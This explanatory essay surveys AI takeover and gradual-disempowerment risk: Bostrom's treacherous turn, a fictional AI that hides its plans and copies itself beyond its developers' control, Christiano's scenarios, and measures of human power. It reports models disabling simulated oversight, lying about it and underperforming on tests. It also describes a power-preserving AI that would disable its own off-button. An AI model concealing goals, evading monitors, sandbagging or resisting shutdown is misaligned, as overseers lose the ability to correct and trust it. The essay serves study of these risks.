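1. Developers build an AI system that is far better than people at planning, persuasion, programming and other useful skills.
2. The system has a goal that its developers did not intend. Bostrom thinks a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal.
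3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off, so the system has a reason to seek all of these.
4. While people can still stop it, the system does best by behaving well and hiding its goal. Bostrom calls the point at which it stops pretending the "treacherous turn".
5. The system gains a decisive advantage, meaning that nobody can stop it any more, and it reshapes the world to suit its goal.

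Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. Without any malice, it might kill people to prevent them from switching it off, and then turn their bodies into paperclips. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) recalls a similar example, which a standard textbook attributes to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI takes over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

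Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a bleaker case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), based mainly on the claim that developers will create AIs with goals they did not intend. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model does well on its tasks, rather than specifying its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same performance. People evolved a taste for sugar because it contains energy, then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI's goals to end up similarly far from what its developers intended. In their fictional scenario, an AI called Sable hides its plans, copies itself to computers outside its developers' control, and gathers money and human helpers before anybody knows there is a conflict.

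If each of Bostrom's five steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five happening would be about 33 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and a takeover could also happen in another way, such as a person telling an AI to seize power. Bales, who sets out a similar chain, guesses that AI will not seek power without limit, partly because he expects people to reduce the risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe, ranging from 10 to 20 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer) to 99.99 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher). Hinton added that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

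### From laboratory tests to a three-year warning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, treats the same danger more cautiously. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In active loss of control, which is what most people mean by an AI takeover, AI systems undermine the people who supervise them. In passive loss of control, which is close to gradual disempowerment, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer in charge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes both kinds in its definition.

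According to the Safety Report, an active loss of control would require an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and has the opportunity where it is deployed. A system that runs cloud computers or part of a power grid has many more opportunities than a customer service chatbot.

Researchers had already seen small examples of concealment in laboratory tests. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and made false statements about what they had done. Other models did worse on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. But the models usually failed in basic ways or revealed what they were doing, and they could not work alone for long. The Safety Report concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

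That conclusion may already be out of date. The length of tasks that AI agents could complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in the nine months to November.

In November Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots with human feedback, gave a much more urgent warning in a series of lectures in Toronto. He said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By this he meant that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He also discussed the July 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

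Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If both figures describe the same year, and only such an AI could take over, then he puts the chance of a takeover, given that such an AI exists, at about 30 per cent (0.10 ÷ 0.33).

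These figures are one person's judgement. But when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, a statement that seems unlikely to help the company sell its products. He also told Patel that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligent AI, though he hopes that AI systems will help to find one that is.

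### A whimper or a bang

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways humanity might lose control: gradually ("going out with a whimper") or suddenly ("going out with a bang").

The gradual loss of power that Christiano calls a whimper begins with goals that are easy to measure. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, of which victims report 600, and it tells its police AI to reduce reported burglaries by 10 per cent. The system could prevent 100 burglaries, or it could make reporting so tedious that one in ten of the victims who would have reported gives up. Either method lowers the figure to 540, and the second would probably cost the city less. People could notice the trick and change the target, but Christiano expects that AI will get better at finding such tricks and people will eventually be unable to keep up. Investors, for example, might own more and more shares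 on paper while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has changed something.

In the sudden loss of control, or "bang", some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training might produce such systems by accident, because being helpful is a good way to gain influence and trainers reward helpfulness. The systems would stay helpful until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off the failures. Humans could also lose control quietly, as when a military commander gives an order that isn't carried out.

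Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, compares gradual disempowerment to Christiano's "whimper", but with AI that is perhaps better aligned. Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes decisive risk, in which one misaligned superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her thought experiment is set in 2040, when disinformation is everywhere and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to organise a response.

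An obvious objection is that humanity recovered after earlier civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more connected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. But those connections also helped countries develop and share vaccines, so her answer is a good reason to expect a wide collapse but a weaker reason to expect a permanent one.

Unlike accumulative risk, gradual disempowerment need not end in a crash. Output could keep rising and elections could continue on schedule, so there might never be a day when people could say they had lost power.

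| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Abrupt, though the AI may prepare in secret for longer | Probably years or decades |
| Intent | AI systems seek control | Nobody has to intend the result |
| Who acts | One AI system, or several that cooperate | Employers, officials and customers, each for their own reasons |
| Visibility | Hidden at first, then obvious | In plain view, but easy to mistake for progress or ordinary politics |
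| Would aligning each AI be enough? | Mostly, unless people order an AI to seize power | No, according to Kulveit and colleagues; Davidson thinks it would probably prevent a loss by all humans, but not by most of them |
| Reversibility | Probably none once the AI can resist | Easy at first, then more costly, and perhaps impossible in the end |

### How dependence could prepare a sudden loss

A gradual loss of power could also be followed by a sudden loss of control. Suppose 200 people know how to run a country's power grid by hand, and an emergency would require at least 60 of them. The grid company gives the work to AI and lets the number of trained staff fall by 10 per cent a year. It has 63 left after eleven years and 56 after twelve. Nobody would notice anything unusual in the twelfth year, but by then a software failure that would have been a nuisance in the first year would leave the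 country unable to restore the supply until it trained more people.

Retraining a few operators would be costly but possible, as long as the AI did not resist. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plans on this difference between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. The company's dependence would give an AI with unwanted goals a good moment to act and a strong bargaining position.

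Gradual disempowerment would also give AI the opportunity that, according to the Safety Report, it needs for a takeover. An AI system that already manages payments, drafts orders for the police and controls supply lines has less left to seize to gain control. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He thought people would eventually be unable to reverse this, because the system could stop them and almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI, would oppose the reversal.

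Christiano's 2019 essay gives reason to doubt that people would get a clear warning before a very large failure. If companies fix small failures quickly, there may be no medium-sized failure that frightens governments into acting first. The people looking for signs of trouble would also have to use AI, since they could not check so much activity themselves, and their AI might have the same faults.

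A takeover does not require this kind of dependence. In his interview with Patel, Christiano explained how a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to control. Keeping trained staff at power stations would do little to protect against such a system, though it would make many smaller failures easier to survive.

### Why the existing-politics view hardly reaches the sudden case

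People who hold the existing-politics view can find support in Christiano's "whimper" scenario, where he wrote that the loss of control might not look very different in the short term from companies lobbying against the public interest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupts the food supply. Chin and colleagues think such losses have been possible for a long time, and they cite an earlier argument that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it.

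That argument does not work well against the sudden case. A president has far more power than a cleaner, but neither could stop the AI systems that Christiano describes. People who never had any say over interest rates could still be killed. The comparison with impersonal systems also fails in the most important respect, because a market has no plans that it could conceal from its regulators. Politics matters mostly beforehand, when companies and governments decide whether to build such systems. Voters have little control over those decisions now, which makes the danger worse, but the danger itself is still new.

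Reversibility also separates the new-risk view from most of the history its critics cite. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Black citizens of Alabama had almost no influence over their state's government in 1950, but they still had some means of gaining it. Black residents made up about three-quarters of Montgomery's bus passengers, and from December 1955 they boycotted the buses for more than a year, until a Supreme Court ruling ended bus segregation there. Measuring only their influence in 1950 would have missed the bus company's need for their fares and the courts' power to overrule the state. The new-risk view is partly a prediction that means like these will disappear.

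### Whether to wait

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a takeover or a coup. By the time a takeover or coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents will resist any attempt to stop it. A gradual problem would give people time to see what was wrong, and they would have better AI to help them fix it. If nearly everyone were losing power, nearly everyone would have a reason to act. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later.

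Kulveit and colleagues already give the main reply in their paper. They expect the ways people correct institutions to break down as AI replaces people. The bargaining model shows how early citizens would then have to act. In its first row, citizens supplied 60 per cent of the ruler's income, and no bargain was possible once their share fell below 5 per cent. If their share falls by three percentage points a year, it drops below 5 per cent in the nineteenth year. If it takes six years to campaign for and pass a law, citizens have to start by about the twelfth year. They would still be supplying 24 per cent of the ruler's income then, and might not see much wrong.

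People could lose skills as well as leverage. The Safety Report describes a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it. In another experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These effects are small, and hospitals could make doctors practise without AI. But officials who had not written a law or checked a budget themselves for twenty years might find it much harder to take the work back.

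Governments may also spend their time on more visible problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a scenario around 2049 in which governments rescue one collapsing industry after another while people's role in the economy slowly shrinks. The scenario isn't evidence, but it describes a common weakness of governments.

*Position* (2026) recommends taxing AI by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) it processes, and concludes that governments should pass such a tax before they lose their reason to. As support, it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The argument about timing does not depend on that claim, but it does assume that AI will lead governments to lose interest in citizens who can still vote, which nobody has yet seen happen.

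Acting early can also do harm. A law that protects the wrong jobs could make medicine or housing more expensive for decades. The labour share has also fallen slowly so far. Davidson's advice seems sensible for questions that will be easier to answer later, such as how an economy run mostly by AI would set prices. It seems risky for protections that people could win only while others still need them, such as a constitutional right to an income or a rule that human officers must command the police. If Christiano is right about the next three years, the sudden danger deserves most of the attention now. But some measures, such as keeping people in command of the police, would help against both the sudden danger and the gradual one.

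### Signs that people are losing influence

Waiting is safer if people can tell how much influence they still have. Researchers and governments could track at least four signs of this, though each can be misleading.

A steady decline in the share of a state's revenue that comes from labour would be one warning sign of a gradual loss of power. In rich democracies, personal income tax and social security contributions make up about half of tax revenue on average. This is an imperfect measure, because income tax also falls on dividends and rent, and the share would drop if a government raised its sales tax.

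For the army and police, the smallest number of people who could carry out an order by themselves is a more useful measure than the total number of staff. Suppose an army keeps 50,000 soldiers, but 100 technicians can operate all the drones needed to clear protesters from the capital. The government could then clear the protesters even if the other 49,900 soldiers refused to take part. Governments are unlikely to publish the smallest number needed, but a legislature could at least set a minimum for it.

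Responsiveness is the most direct sign, and probably the hardest to track over time. Gilens and Page's estimate of average citizens' influence had a standard error of 0.08. If researchers repeated the study twenty years later with the same precision, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of about 0.11 (√(0.08² + 0.08²)), so they could be confident of a change only if it were larger than about 0.22. The original estimate was 0.03, so they could not detect even a complete loss of the influence it measured.

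Governments could also publish how often people get automated decisions reversed, but this figure alone would reveal little about how often the decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2,000 of them wrong. If one in ten victims appeals and wins, the agency reverses 200 decisions. If its errors later double to 4,000 but only one victim in twenty appeals and wins, it still reverses 200. Independent auditors could detect the change by checking 1,000 random decisions each year, where they would expect to find about 20 errors in the first case and 40 in the second. They would also need to check whether the agency changed its rule after losing appeals. The officials who ran Robodebt did not change theirs for years.

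### Measuring power in bits

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv tried to measure power more generally by defining an agent's "empowerment" as the channel capacity between its actions and the later state of the world. Engineers use channel capacity to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the action is the message, and empowerment measures how much of it an observer could recover by looking at what happened afterwards.

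Call the action A and the later state S′. The information that they share, their mutual information, is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S′) that the agent could produce by varying how often it takes each action. In the table, the agent chooses each button equally often, which gives the maximum in all five cases.

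| Options | Uncertainty before knowing the action | Uncertainty after | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons with four different results | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Four buttons, with two leading to each of two results | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Four buttons with the same result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two buttons that each work 90% of the time and otherwise do the opposite | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
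| Two buttons that each give either result half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

A commander is in the fourth row if his troops carry out nine out of ten orders and do the opposite of the tenth. If they still salute him but obey only half his orders and do the opposite of the rest, he has no power over the result.

The measure gives very different results for individuals and groups. In a large election between two candidates, a single voter has almost no empowerment, but all the voters together have one bit. Adding up the individual figures would therefore miss most of the voters' joint power.

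Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, note that channel capacity is hard to compute and does not refer to people's goals. They proposed a measure based on how many different goals a person could achieve. In the latest version, from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a person's power is

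log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …),

where each C is the chance that she would achieve one possible goal if she tried, with a discount for delay. Somebody who can be sure of achieving any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, so four certain options again give 2 bits.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. If a woman can choose between two jobs and is certain to get the one she picks, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, so she has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two agencies, each of which will toss a coin to give her one of its two jobs, her best chance of getting any particular job is ½. The sum over the four jobs is then 4 × (½)² = 1, so she has 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because her choice has the same influence on where she ends up. Heitzig and Potham's measure is closer to what most people mean by power.

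They also combine individuals' power in a way that gives more weight to people with little of it. At a moderate setting for inequality aversion, a group's total is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−power) over its members. Two people with 1 bit of power each have a total of −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If one has 10 bits, enough to choose among 1,024 outcomes, and the other has none, the total is slightly less than 0. At this setting, no increase in the first person's power could make up for the second person losing her last bit. An AI system that tried to raise this total would therefore have a reason to avoid concentrating power.

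Heitzig and Potham propose giving AI systems this aim and calculate how such a system might behave in simple situations. It would avoid offering people more options than they could handle, and would sometimes ask for confirmation before following an order. But it would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if that helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham say their measures almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, so they advise against having an AI pursue the measure as hard as it can.

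Helping one person can harm another. An AI representative may, for example, get its owner an earlier hospital appointment by pushing someone else's back. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested AI assistants in small simulated worlds that a user shared with a bystander. Assistants that tried to benefit the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of these worlds, depending on the assistant's aim and abilities.

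Researchers cannot yet use any of these measures to work out how much power the citizens of a real country have. They would need a model of how every action affects the country, and a list of the goals that count. The choice of goals matters a great deal because, if all goals count equally, a phone with 1,024 ringtones gives its owner 10 bits of power, while a deciding vote on whether to go to war gives 1. The measures might also miss the kind of power that Lukes described. If a chatbot persuaded people never to want a clean-air rule, they would score just as highly as before, provided they could still get one by trying.

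The measures are more useful in small, well-defined settings. Suppose a woman whose benefits have stopped can send in new evidence, ask for a hearing or do nothing. If her payment stays at zero whichever she chooses, she has 0 bits of power over her income.
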